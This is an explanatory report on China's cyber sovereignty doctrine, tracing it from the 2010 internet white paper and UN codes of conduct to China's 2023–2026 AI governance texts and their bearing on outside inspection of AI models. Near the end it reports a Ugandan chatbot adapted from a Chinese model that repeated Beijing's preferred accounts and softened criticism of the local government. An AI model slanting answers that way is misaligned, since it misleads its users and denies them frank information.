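# China's cyber sovereignty doctrine and its positions on AI governance

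## How China came to argue for sovereignty over the internet

Cyber sovereignty is the Chinese government's principle that each state has the right to govern the internet within its territory and to take part as an equal in making international rules for it. The Chinese term is also translated as "internet sovereignty" or "network sovereignty". China first explained the idea at length in 2010, when the dispute was about search engines and censorship. Its diplomats now use much the same language about artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2026 China presented a wider principle, "digital sovereignty", to the United Nations. It adds the right of each state to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products. Cyber sovereignty could conflict with some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, which would let outsiders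 test a country's models or inspect its data centres.

### Sovereignty and non-interference

In international law, a sovereign state has supreme authority within its own territory and is the legal equal of every other state. The UN Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and a later paragraph of the same article bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Governments often quote that paragraph against one another, but according to a commentary cited in the UN International Law Commission's 2025 report, its drafters meant it to restrain the UN, not its members.

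The rule against intervention between states rests on custom and on later texts. The United Nations General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations bars states from intervening "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever" in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice gave a narrower test in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a guide for lawyers from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, uses the definition from that judgment, under which a state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another state over a choice that the other state may make freely, such as its political or economic system. Merely criticising censorship abroad is not intervention under that test, and neither is an inspection that the host state has agreed to.

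China's own version of the rule dates from 1954, when it signed an agreement with India on trade with Tibet. The preamble listed five principles: mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. These Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence have been part of Chinese diplomacy ever since. *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* discusses Xi's address on their seventieth anniversary, in which he called them "a powerful rallying force" for developing countries. Newly independent governments saw non-interference as protection from stronger states, and China still presents it that way.

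### Who runs domain names

Territorial authority fits the internet less well than it fits land, because the network works only if everyone shares certain resources. The directory of domain names is the clearest example. To reach a website, a computer has to turn the site's name into a numerical address by working down a hierarchy of directories. The top directory, a small file called the root zone, records who operates each ending, such as ".com" or ".cn". Whoever controls that file could, in principle, remove a country's ending from the common directory.

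Since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has coordinated the system. Engineers, companies, user groups and governments all take part in making its rules, an arrangement called multistakeholder governance. In multilateral governance, states make the rules among themselves, usually through the UN, and consult others if they choose to.

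Under the multistakeholder arrangement, the US Department of Commerce had to authorise every change to the root zone until 2016. Negotiators at the United Nations information society summit, which met in 2003 and 2005, wrote in a draft that "for historical reasons" this task had rested with "a single government", while all governments had an equal role in governing the internet. American officials saw no need to give states a larger role. *The Necessity of an Inclusive, Transparent and Participatory Internet* (2012), by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, credited the multistakeholder model with the internet's growth and with freedom of expression online. Russia, China and many developing countries replied that the model naturally favoured the West because ICANN and the largest technology companies were already there, as McKune recounts in *An Analysis of the International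 Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015).

Neither side changed its position much. At NETmundial, a conference on internet governance that Brazil hosted in April 2014, President Dilma Rousseff declared that there was "no opposition" between the two approaches. CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) reports that Russia, India and China nonetheless restated their support for a UN-led system with governments at the centre. NTIA took the same meeting as proof that the multistakeholder approach worked better than talks between governments. Washington had already announced that it would give up its role over the root zone, and in October 2016 it handed that role to the ICANN community rather than the UN. This removed China's most concrete grievance, but China still preferred that states make the rules.

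### The white paper and the code of conduct

On 8 June 2010 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese cabinet's press office, published a white paper, *The Internet in China* (2010). Google had shut down its mainland search engine a few months earlier after a public row with Beijing over censorship, and Saiget (2010), in *China defends Internet 'Great Firewall'*, read the paper as a defence of the right to censor and a warning to foreign governments to respect it. But much of the paper is about cables, online shopping and the 384 million Chinese who were online at the end of 2009. The claim to sovereignty comes in the chapter on security: "Within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty." Under that chapter, foreigners and foreign companies in China may use the internet but must obey Chinese law. It also lists what the law forbids anyone to publish,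 including state secrets, pornography, rumours and material "damaging state honor and interests".

In the last chapter, the office called for an "authoritative and just" body under the UN to administer the internet, with equal rights for all countries in managing its basic resources. This demand is logically separate from the demand to control content at home, since a state can police content without any say over the root zone, and many do. Chinese officials framed both as matters of sovereignty, so that they could treat foreign objections to censorship and American control of the root zone as affronts to it.

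Fayette (2010), in *China's White Paper on the Internet and Internet Sovereignty*, called national internet sovereignty a new idea that had drawn little press. Fayette contrasted it with the 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which the American writer John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no authority online.

China took the idea to the UN the following year, together with Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. On 12 September 2011 the four countries' ambassadors asked the Secretary-General to circulate a draft "international code of conduct for information security", which is annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011). Russia contributed at least as much to the code's origins as China did. McKune traces its main concepts to proposals that Russia made at the UN in 1999. The proposals made no progress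 there, but members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping of China, Russia and Central Asian states, later developed them. The members adopted a plan of action on information security in 2007 and a formal agreement in 2009.

A state that subscribed to the code would have made eleven pledges. Some were unremarkable, such as helping developing countries and settling disputes peacefully. Others addressed the central dispute. Subscribers were to help curb information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability", a phrase broad enough to cover much journalism. They were to respect freedom of information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations", and to promote a "multilateral, transparent and democratic" system for managing the internet. They were also to try to stop states from using core technologies and other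 advantages to undermine another country's independent control of its own information technology. Similar complaints about supply have since become familiar in arguments over AI chips.

The preamble described policy authority over the internet as "the sovereign right of States". The sponsors had borrowed that line. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, pointed out in 2011 that the preamble was full of language from the UN information society summit, whose texts Western governments had also accepted.

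The code was voluntary, with no reporting duty, no inspections and no body to judge whether subscribers complied. Many Western governments still dismissed it as an attempt to justify more state control over online content and the internet's governing bodies (Grigsby 2015, *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*). The two camps met again in Dubai in December 2012, at a UN conference on telecommunications, where the United States and many of its allies refused to sign the resulting treaty. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, disclosed how widely the United States and its partners were spying on the world's communications. His disclosures made accusations that Washington exploited its dominant position online sound much more credible.

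The sponsors tried again in this climate. The United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015) contained a revised code, with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as additional sponsors. The table shows the main changes, as McKune and Grigsby describe them.

| Subject | Code of 2011 | Code of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | China, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | The same four, with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan |
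| Freedom of information | Subject to national laws and regulations | Subject to the restrictions that the international covenant on civil and political rights allows |
| Role of the state | States "lead all elements of society" on information security | States cooperate with companies and civil society |
| Running the internet | Promote a multilateral system | All states "must play the same role" in international governance |

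Grigsby thought these changes were "more a shift in style and presentation" than one of substance, and that they were aimed at developing and middle-income countries, since the sponsors had offered the West nothing. McKune was more worried by the new wording on rights, because a selective quotation from a human rights treaty is harder to attack than a reference to national law and might let governments present existing censorship as lawful. The sponsors had not put the text to a vote, and in January 2015 it was still an annex to a letter.

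### Wuzhen

By then China also had its own forum, the World Internet Conference, which first met from 19 to 21 November 2014 in Wuzhen, a canal town near Shanghai. Its chief organiser, according to The China Project's *Global internet leaders kiss the ring in Wuzhen* (2017), was Lu Wei, a propaganda official who headed the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. HuffPost put attendance at about 1,000, including executives from Apple and Facebook. Carsten (2014) reported in *At China online coming-out party, Beijing spells out Internet control ambition* that guests could often open websites blocked elsewhere in China, but that reporters had instructions in the media handbook not to question speakers during sessions. Fadi Chehadé, then head of ICANN, was more hopeful, concluding that China had decided to stop being a bystander in how the internet is run.

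The organisers wanted the meeting to end with a joint declaration. They pushed a draft under guests' hotel-room doors at 11 pm on the second day and asked for changes by 8 the next morning, when many participants had already checked out, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors*. The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) printed the full text. Most of the draft's nine points cover topics such as bandwidth, e-commerce and the protection of children, but the second is a call for everyone to "respect Internet sovereignty of all countries".

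Mueller (2014) reports in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit* that one guest, Izumi Aizu of Tama University in Tokyo, told the organisers he had enjoyed the conference but that the deadline was impossible to meet and contradicted the meeting's own slogan, "shared and governed by all". The draft also did not mention the multistakeholder approach or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The closing speakers did not mention the declaration, and the conference never adopted it. In September 2015, before Xi's state visit to Washington, the government again sought signatures, this time asking American technology companies for written pledges, according to Amnesty International's *Tech companies must reject China's repressive internet rules*.

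President Xi Jinping spoke at the second conference, in December 2015. His speech, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2015), put "respect for cyber sovereignty" first among four principles for reforming global internet governance. Its opening salutations show that all five of China's co-sponsors on the revised code sent a prime minister or first deputy prime minister, including Dmitry Medvedev of Russia, and that the president of Pakistan also attended. No senior Americans attended. Adam Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Final Thoughts on China's World Internet Conference*, considered the speech the main outcome of the meeting and found the Chinese hosts plainly sensitive about the low attendance from the United States and its friends. More than 2,000 people from over 120 countries and regions took part, according to the closing text translated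 in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative*.

Xi also made a concession, at least in words, in the old dispute about who makes the rules. He asked for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" and said that companies, engineers, non-governmental bodies and individual citizens should have a role, but he did not say who would decide when they disagreed with governments.

The conference's later development suggests what he may have meant. Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai headlined the 2017 meeting, according to The Star's *China's grand internet vision is starting to ring hollow* (2018). The 2018 meeting was the first without a member of the Communist Party's top committee, which the South China Morning Post's *China reasserts its right to manage the internet its own way* took as an apparent downgrading. In July 2022 the organisers turned the event into a permanent international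 organisation based in Beijing. World Internet Conference (2024) names six founders: the mobile operators' association GSMA, two Chinese state bodies that handle network emergencies and domain names, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and a research laboratory in Zhejiang province. It counts 190 members from around 40 countries, which are institutions, companies and individuals rather than states. On paper, then, the main platform for China's case for rule by states has a multistakeholder membership. But its first director-general, Zhuang Rongwen, also headed a government regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Li reported in *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*.

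Zhejiang's provincial government still organises the annual summit, with UN agencies among its supporters, according to China Daily's *2026 WIC Wuzhen Summit set for November, focusing on openness* (2026). The latest summit, in November 2026, was mainly about open-source AI. It drew about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions, according to People's Daily's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

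### From control of the internet to checks on AI

Two terms are needed to connect this history with AI safety. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and can range from exchanging reports to admitting foreign inspectors. An intrusive commitment is a promise that gives outsiders access to a state's facilities, data or models, or a say over what it may do with them. For example, a government makes an intrusive commitment if it agrees to let foreign experts test its AI models for dangerous abilities, but not if it only promises to run the tests itself.

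The codes of 2011 and 2015 did not provide for outside inspections, and hardly anyone called for them in the disputes that shaped the doctrine. The outsiders China had in mind were Google, which would no longer censor its search results, the foreign governments that supported Google, and the US Commerce Department, which oversaw the internet's root zone. An inspector counting chips in a data centre under a treaty China had signed would be different from any of these. It is therefore an open question whether a doctrine built to protect control of the internet also rules out outside checks on AI.

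## What the doctrine claims, and where it is disputed

The doctrine's own texts partly explain what it claims. Xi outlined the doctrine at Wuzhen in 2015, Chinese research institutes turned it into a list of rights in 2019, and the government sent a legal version to the United Nations in December 2021.

### From a speech to a legal position

Xi offered four principles for reforming internet governance: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. Under the first, Xi said, each country could choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and could take part in international governance as an equal. He said no country should pursue "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs or support online activities that undermine another's national security. The other three principles also put some limits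 on states. No country should seek "absolute security" at the expense of others, and internet users had a right to express their minds, within the law.

Xi's five proposals were more practical. He urged countries to build more internet infrastructure, use the network for cultural exchange, develop the online economy, cooperate on security and make internet governance fairer. He offered developing countries investment and technical support, and called for an international convention against terrorism in cyberspace. But he did not define interference or say whether cyber sovereignty was a legal right or a political aim.

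In October 2019 the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University filled part of this gap with a paper. The World Internet Conference's *Network Sovereignty* (2019), officially titled *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice* in English, defines the concept as a state's "supremacy and independence" over the infrastructure, entities, behaviour and information in its territory. It derives from this the rights of independence, equality, jurisdiction and self-defence. One of the presenters acknowledged that countries held divergent views and invited comments, "whether agreement or disagreement", according to China Daily (2019).

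The institutes have since revised the paper at least three times, with more co-sponsors. The second version, Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), added a list of obligations and a claim to jurisdiction over some conduct abroad. The third, Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2021), added a section on legal status and a list of its ten experts, including Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield. The fourth, Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2023), turned to AI, satellite internet and the "decoupling" of supply chains.

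Scholars wrote these papers, but in December 2021 the Chinese government reused much of the third version, often word for word, in its own paper on how sovereignty applies in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* lists the government's paper beside a shorter one on international rules that the foreign ministry had released in October.

### Four rights and their limits

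In its submission, China listed four rights and, separately, a set of obligations and general principles. The table matches each right with the closest bans and duties.

| Right | What a state may do | What other states may not do | Duties of the state itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Choose its own path of cyber development, model of governance and internet policies | Intervene in its "survival, security and development" in cyberspace, or support separatists online | Leave other states the same choice |
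| Equality | Take part in international governance and help write the rules | Use a lead in technology or data to interfere with it or isolate it | Treat all other states as equals, whatever their size or wealth |
| Jurisdiction | Make laws, administer them and try cases over infrastructure, entities, activities and data at home, and over some conduct abroad | Enter its networks without permission | Protect the lawful rights of people and companies at home, and promote openness and freedom along with order |
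| Defence | Build up its cyber security and take "lawful and reasonable measures" under the UN Charter | Spy on it, steal its data or damage its systems | Settle disputes peacefully, and not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state |

Independence is the broadest of the four, because the choice must be "free from any external interference" and China named no exceptions. China also left out coercion, on which the International Court of Justice based its test for intervention in 1986. Under China's wording, a foreign government that cut off supplies of a technology might therefore be intervening in another state's "development", even if it was not trying to force any decision on that state. The 2023 paper's annex on state practice suggests how much independence may cover. It includes Nigeria, which suspended Twitter from June 2021 until early 2022 after the company deleted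 a post by President Muhammadu Buhari and froze his account for twelve hours.

The claim to equality continues the old argument about domain names. In the October 2021 paper, China again asked for an equal part in managing and distributing "international Internet resources". It also warned against using technological, economic or political power to block important network resources and so endanger supply chains.

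China's submission divides cyberspace into four layers to describe jurisdiction. The physical layer consists of cables, servers and basic telecommunications services. The logical layer consists of technical standards, the application layer of software, data and online content, and the social layer of users and platforms. In China's view, a state has authority in every layer, but should keep the internet interoperable when it sets technical standards. The submission does not mention AI, but an AI model running in a Chinese data centre would fall under China's jurisdiction in at least the application layer, because it is software, and the physical layer, because it runs on servers there.

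The rules for conduct abroad have changed more than any other part of the doctrine. In 2019 the institutes wrote only that a state might ask other countries for judicial help against online acts that seriously harmed it. By 2021 China claimed a right to "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over activities abroad that have a "genuine and substantial connection" to it. It did not say who would decide whether a connection was genuine. The 2023 paper nonetheless condemns "long-arm jurisdiction" by "a very few countries" as a form of hegemony. It would forbid a state to obtain data directly from companies or individuals abroad unless the law there allows it. It also cites, without objection, the European Union's data protection regulation, which applies to some companies outside Europe, as a case of a government extending its sovereignty.

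On defence the texts are thin. China listed no measures that a state may take and gave no threshold for taking them.

The ban on entering another state's networks has become stricter. The 2020 version covered only critical infrastructure and systems closely related to a country's sovereignty, security and development interests. From 2021 it covered all of another country's infrastructure, and in the submission China added an explicit ban on digital espionage. In every version, the ban applies to access "without permission". Under this wording, a state that invites foreign experts to examine a data centre gives up none of the four rights, because letting them in is an exercise of its own jurisdiction. In the October paper China also said that states could share information and hold technical exchanges "on a voluntary basis". China therefore opposes uninvited inspection in these texts but leaves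 governments free to accept inspection by agreement.

### The clause in the Cybersecurity Law

Chinese legislators began writing the principle into domestic law well before the submission. As a Chinese researcher pointed out in China Daily (2016), the National Security Law of July 2015 requires the government to protect sovereignty, security and development interests in cyberspace. The Cybersecurity Law followed in 2016 and took effect on 1 June 2017. According to the 2020 version of the institutes' paper, "safeguarding national sovereignty in cyberspace" is a fundamental purpose of that law.

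A statement of purpose creates no specific duties, but it shows officials and courts what the more detailed rules are for. *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace* (Triolo and Webster, 2017) placed the law at the centre of a new legal framework for Chinese cyberspace. It introduced a translated article in which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said it was drafting security reviews for network products and services, checking critical systems in finance, energy and transport for risks, and regulating how companies collected personal information and moved it across borders. In 2021 legislators also included national sovereignty among the aims of the Data Security Law, and rules on exporting data followed. Sovereignty in cyberspace is therefore already a matter of domestic law for companies operating in China, whatever its standing between states.

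### Rule or principle

It is disputed whether respect for sovereignty is a rule in its own right or only a principle from which other rules derive. Suppose that one state's hackers enter another state's foreign ministry, copy files and leave without damaging anything. The ban on intervention probably does not cover this, since the hackers have not coerced the ministry into any decision. If sovereignty is a rule, the break-in may still be unlawful. The victim could then demand that it stop, or could take countermeasures, which are responses that the law would not otherwise permit. If sovereignty is only a principle, the victim may have no legal claim.

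International courts have held that a state can violate another state's sovereignty offline. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping for mines in Albania's waters. Governments disagree about whether a state also violates sovereignty by hacking into computers in another country.

Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, counted 27 states that had stated a position individually and 55 African Union states that had done so jointly. Most of the world's other governments had stated none. The table groups some of the positions in his survey.

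| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty by itself creates no specific rule for cyber operations | United Kingdom; Australia takes a similar view, and Israel is not ready to accept such a rule |
| Unclear | United States |
| Sovereignty is a rule, and unauthorised access can be enough to break it | France, Brazil, Romania, the African Union states and, by implication, China |
| Sovereignty is a rule, but a breach generally requires harmful effects | Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Italy, New Zealand, Poland |

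Britain's attorney general set out the sceptical view in 2018, and the government repeated it in 2021. Its reasoning, given in CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)*, is that a ban on state conduct must have a clear basis in custom or treaty, and the general concept of sovereignty does not supply one. CCDCOE also records the opposite view. Norway that year called sovereignty "not just a principle, but also a primary rule", and Brazil called it a "standalone rule", relying on the Corfu Channel judgment.

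The American position has been less clear. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that there did not appear to be a rule making every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace unlawful. A year later, the United States accepted that some operations short of intervention could break international law, but did not say which rule they would break. Chatham House had already noted that a 2017 Pentagon memorandum, which was close to the British view, was in tension with what other American officials were saying.

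Those who share the British view argue that nobody can say where a violation of sovereignty would begin, since almost any contact with a foreign computer changes something on it. They also argue that under a broad rule, governments would constantly have to declare breaches, and the public would expect them to retaliate. Kułaga adds a self-interested motive: such a rule would limit the offensive operations that these governments want to carry out.

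The complaint about vagueness is the weaker of these arguments, because the ban on intervention is also vague. As Kułaga points out, the International Court of Justice has never defined coercion short of force. Without a rule on sovereignty, states would also have fewer rights online than on land and, as Finland argued in its statement, many hostile operations would carry no legal responsibility.

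China's wording leaves some room for interpretation about whether sovereignty is a principle or a rule. In the English text of its submission, China called sovereignty "a legally binding principle", but also said that violating it would be a wrongful act, which makes it work like a rule. The institutes were more direct and wrote "principle and rule". The Chinese text of their 2023 paper attributes both words to China's submission, while the paper's English text attributes only "principle" to it.

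On this narrow question, China is closer to France and Germany than Britain is. The 2023 paper emphasizes this agreement, quoting the Netherlands, Germany, Norway, Italy and others in support of sovereignty as a binding norm. But those governments were describing a rule against hostile operations by other states, and agreeing with China on that rule does not commit them to its views on online content.

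For this reason Kułaga puts China and Russia in a separate group, which he thinks is mainly concerned with the state's authority over its own people. He compares their approach to the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin's theory of absolute sovereignty, and finds it hard to reconcile with the principle that sovereignty is subject to international law. China was somewhat more careful in its submission than this suggests, writing that states may regulate online content "in accordance with national and international law". The corresponding line in the Chinese text of the institutes' paper has only "according to law".

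### Censorship, borders and hacking

Critics have long argued that cyber sovereignty mainly protects censorship. Hao, a retired Chinese army general, acknowledged the objection in an American defence journal and wrote that it was aimed mostly at China's internet firewalls. The best evidence for the critics' view comes from officials at China's internet regulator, who called the management of online opinion the most important task of propaganda work in the 2017 article that Triolo and Webster introduced. They warned that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it mastered the internet. They reported that the authorities had received nearly 40 million complaints about online material in 2016 and had dealt effectively with at least 92 percent of the harmful information.

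Xi replied in 2015 that order "is the guarantee for freedom". In the submission, China accepted a duty to protect the lawful rights of people and companies and to promote openness. But each government decides for itself which rights are lawful and what content harms the public interest, and the submission includes no procedure for anyone else to question the decision. China defended strict national control of the internet at a UN working group in mid-September 2019, and 27 states later issued a separate statement calling for a "free, open" cyberspace, McCarthy reported in the South China Morning Post. These critics object to how governments use their jurisdiction, but few deny that states have it, and democracies also ban some material online.

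Another objection is that territory is the wrong basis for governing a global network. The American scholar Milton Mueller, whom Kułaga quotes, argued in 2020 that a state seeking sovereignty in cyberspace can either cut its digital links to the outside world and govern an isolated network, or fight other states for control of all of cyberspace.

The institutes have denied since 2019 that they want to break up the internet, and China included a duty to prevent "fragmentation" in its submission. They have a good answer on equipment, because every cable and server on land is in some country. Kułaga found that states that have addressed the point generally agree that they have jurisdiction over the parts of cyberspace on their territory. Mueller's objection has more force against claims over the shared parts, such as protocols and domain names, which work only if everyone uses the same ones.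 In 2020 the institutes conceded that cyberspace "breaks the traditional geographical limits" and that some powers were still shifting between states and other bodies. But their examples of sovereignty in practice included Russia's 2019 law preparing the country's internet to run without foreign servers, which is hard to reconcile with their assurances about fragmentation.

China's critics also accuse it of breaking its own rule. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, and Beijing denied it. Under the standard China gave the UN five months later, such a break-in would be unlawful even if it did no damage. Britain, however, holds that the victims would need to show a prohibited intervention or the breach of another established rule. Showing that the hackers were private criminals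 would not be enough to clear China, because China also says a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks.

Chinese authors usually respond with accusations of their own. In the 2023 paper, they wrote that a small number of countries were openly conducting offensive operations and spreading the technology for them. If the charges against China are true, they are stronger evidence about its willingness to follow the rule than about whether the rule is a good one. They would also give other governments a reason not to rely on China's word alone in an agreement on AI.

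### What Chinese authors mean by the term

The doctrine is less settled inside China than its official versions suggest. In a Chinese-language discussion on a Fudan University website, Fang Binxing and Wang Jun start from different ideas of what cyberspace is. Fang, a computer scientist often called the father of the Great Firewall, treats a country's networks as part of its territory. He argues that the equipment stands on national soil and that the space it creates resembles a ship or an aircraft, over which a state keeps authority even on the high seas. Wang describes cyberspace as a mixture of physical and social elements with no clear national borders, and writes of a new era of "sovereignty 2.0".

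Fang defended his position at greater length in *网络空间主权研究* (Fang, Zou and Zhu, 2016), which calls cyber sovereignty a natural extension of state sovereignty and sets out to refute several views that deny its existence. The difference between Fang and Wang could matter in practice. If a network is territory, a foreigner who probes a server in China has in effect crossed the border, whatever the purpose, but if cyberspace has no clear borders, governments have to work out which kinds of access count as a violation. Hao's list of objections suggests a similar unease, since it also includes the conflict between sovereignty and a role for companies and civil society in governing the internet.

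The use of related terms has changed too. In 2021 the institutes distinguished cyber sovereignty from "information sovereignty", "technological sovereignty", "data sovereignty" and "digital sovereignty". They said scholars mostly used "information sovereignty" for control of content, and they credited "digital sovereignty" to the European Union, which wanted to act independently in the digital world. In 2026, according to Fudan University, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called digital sovereignty a key principle put forward by China.

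## How the wording moved from the internet to AI

China presented the principle of digital sovereignty in July 2026, at the first plenary meeting of a new UN forum on security in information technology. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that after "initiating the principle of cyber sovereignty", the country "now puts forward the important principle of respecting digital sovereignty". The ministry called this a step in implementing the Global Governance Initiative, one of four general programmes in which Xi sets out his ideas on world order.

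The ministry thus tied digital sovereignty to both the internet doctrine and China's wider foreign policy. If China's positions on AI grew out of the internet doctrine, its long defence of national control online is the best guide to them, but if they come from its general diplomacy, its conduct in other fields, such as arms control, is at least as good.

### Five texts side by side

The comparison starts with Xi's Wuzhen speech of December 2015. The first major text on AI is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Three weeks later he addressed the World Internet Conference by video, and the ministry summarised his message in *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*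 (2025) came out of an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, Chinese diplomats took *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) to the UN.

| Idea | Speech, 2015 | AI Initiative, October 2023 | Wuzhen message, November 2023 | Action plan, July 2025 | Position paper, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of path | Each country chooses its path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies | No such right; "full respect for differences in policies and practices" | Respect for each country's "Internet development path and governance model" | Support for AI development "in line with their national conditions" | Each country chooses its path of AI development and its AI "technologies, products, and services" |
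| Equality whatever the social system | Equal part in governance; social systems not mentioned | Equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's "size, strength, or social system" | A "more equal and inclusive cyberspace" | "Fairness and inclusiveness", with help for developing countries | A "fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment |
| Non-interference | No interference in other countries' internal affairs | No use of AI to intervene in internal affairs, "social systems and social order" | Absent | Absent, but two calls to respect national sovereignty | A UN Charter principle that applies in cyberspace |
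| No hegemony | No "cyber hegemony" | No "technological monopolies" or coercive measures that disrupt supply | No "hegemony, bloc confrontation and arms race" | Absent; a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" | No "digital intelligent hegemony" |
| Rule-making by states | A multilateral approach in which companies and citizens take part | Consensus among countries, many stakeholders, and talks on a UN institution for AI | Absent | The UN as "main channel", plus a "multi-stakeholder" model | "Leading role of the government", with all stakeholders taking part |

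No idea appears in the same form in all five texts. In 2015 Xi claimed for every country the right to choose its own path. The Initiative omits this right, and later texts restored it in stages. In July 2024 another Shanghai conference issued a declaration that recognised a right to "independent development" and encouraged countries to write AI laws suited to their own conditions. China later reprinted the declaration in *Contribution by China* (2025), a collection of its AI texts for a UN commission. China made the full claim for AI only in 2026, and then extended it to the choice of products. The position paper adds that no country "should be forced to take sides", so a government could now cite digital sovereignty against foreign pressure not to buy Chinese models.

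The texts became more open to non-state participation in rule-making, and then less so. In the Initiative, China welcomed contributions from companies, research institutes and individuals, and the last of the action plan's thirteen points is about building an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". In 2026, China wrote that private sector governance should not replace state governance. This nearly settles who decides when companies and governments disagree, which Xi had left open in 2015. The 2026 paper went to a forum of states, which may explain some of the difference.

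In one paragraph of his 2023 message to the Wuzhen internet conference, Xi asked for respect for cyber sovereignty and for each country's way of governing the internet. A sentence later, he said that China was ready to work with others to implement the new AI Initiative. He did not say that cyber sovereignty covered AI or that the Initiative followed from it, although the conference, held three weeks after the Initiative's launch, would have been the natural place to do so.

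### A rule for suppliers

The principle of non-interference has changed more than the table shows. In the internet texts, China mostly objected to foreign governments and companies that challenged its control of online content. The Initiative applies the principle to the danger from AI systems that one country supplies to another. It says that providers of AI products or services should respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply and "strictly abide by their laws", and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation there.

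The Chinese text of this clause is stronger than the English. In the collection for the UN commission, which includes both, the Chinese version also requires suppliers to accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. It condemns using an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion, where the English has only "AI technologies". Both differences bring the Chinese closer to the internet doctrine. Jurisdiction was one of the four rights China listed for the UN in 2021, and in the 2011 code of conduct China and its co-sponsors had already objected to states that exploited their technological advantages.

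The clause also resembles the rule the State Council Information Office set for foreign internet companies in 2010. Xi repeated that rule as an invitation in 2015, saying that foreign firms were welcome in China "as long as they abide by China's laws". By 2023 China was an exporter of AI, and the Initiative applies the same rule to Chinese companies abroad. Wang (2026) reports in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models handled over half of the world's AI use in February 2026, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

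Wang argues that these exports carry Chinese information controls with them. She cites a China Media Project report on a local-language chatbot in Uganda, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen-3 model, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Repeating Beijing's accounts is hard to reconcile with a ban on manipulating public opinion in other countries. The Ugandan authorities might not object to the softened criticism, and because the Initiative treats the receiving state as the wronged party, a Ugandan user who wanted franker answers would have no grounds for complaint under it.

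Xi said in 2015 that internet users had a right to express their minds. The AI documents (the Initiative, the action plan and the position paper) do not repeat this, though the first two protect personal privacy. Wang also criticizes the action plan for not dealing with freedom of expression or access to information.

### Internet doctrine or general diplomacy

*CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, a 2024 China Brief analysis, makes the fullest case that China's AI positions grew out of its internet doctrine. It traces the concept of "AI sovereignty" in Chinese scholarship. In 2020 the academics Zhao Jun and Li Wanzhen defined it as a country's right to regulate AI internally as it sees fit. Later writers extended it to training data and algorithmic transparency, drawing openly on Chinese legal ideas about cyber sovereignty and data sovereignty.

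But China Brief acknowledges that the term did not appear in policy documents. The only Party member it found using the term directly was a delegate to an advisory body, who was citing Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia. Huang promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should build its own AI infrastructure and protect its language and culture. The term therefore reached China at least partly through Nvidia, which sells chips for such infrastructure.

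The foreign ministry also did not mention cyber sovereignty when it launched the Initiative. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) places the Initiative under Xi's general programmes for development, security and civilisation. It lists the Initiative's core components, including equality, risk testing and help for developing countries, but omits the clause on sovereignty.

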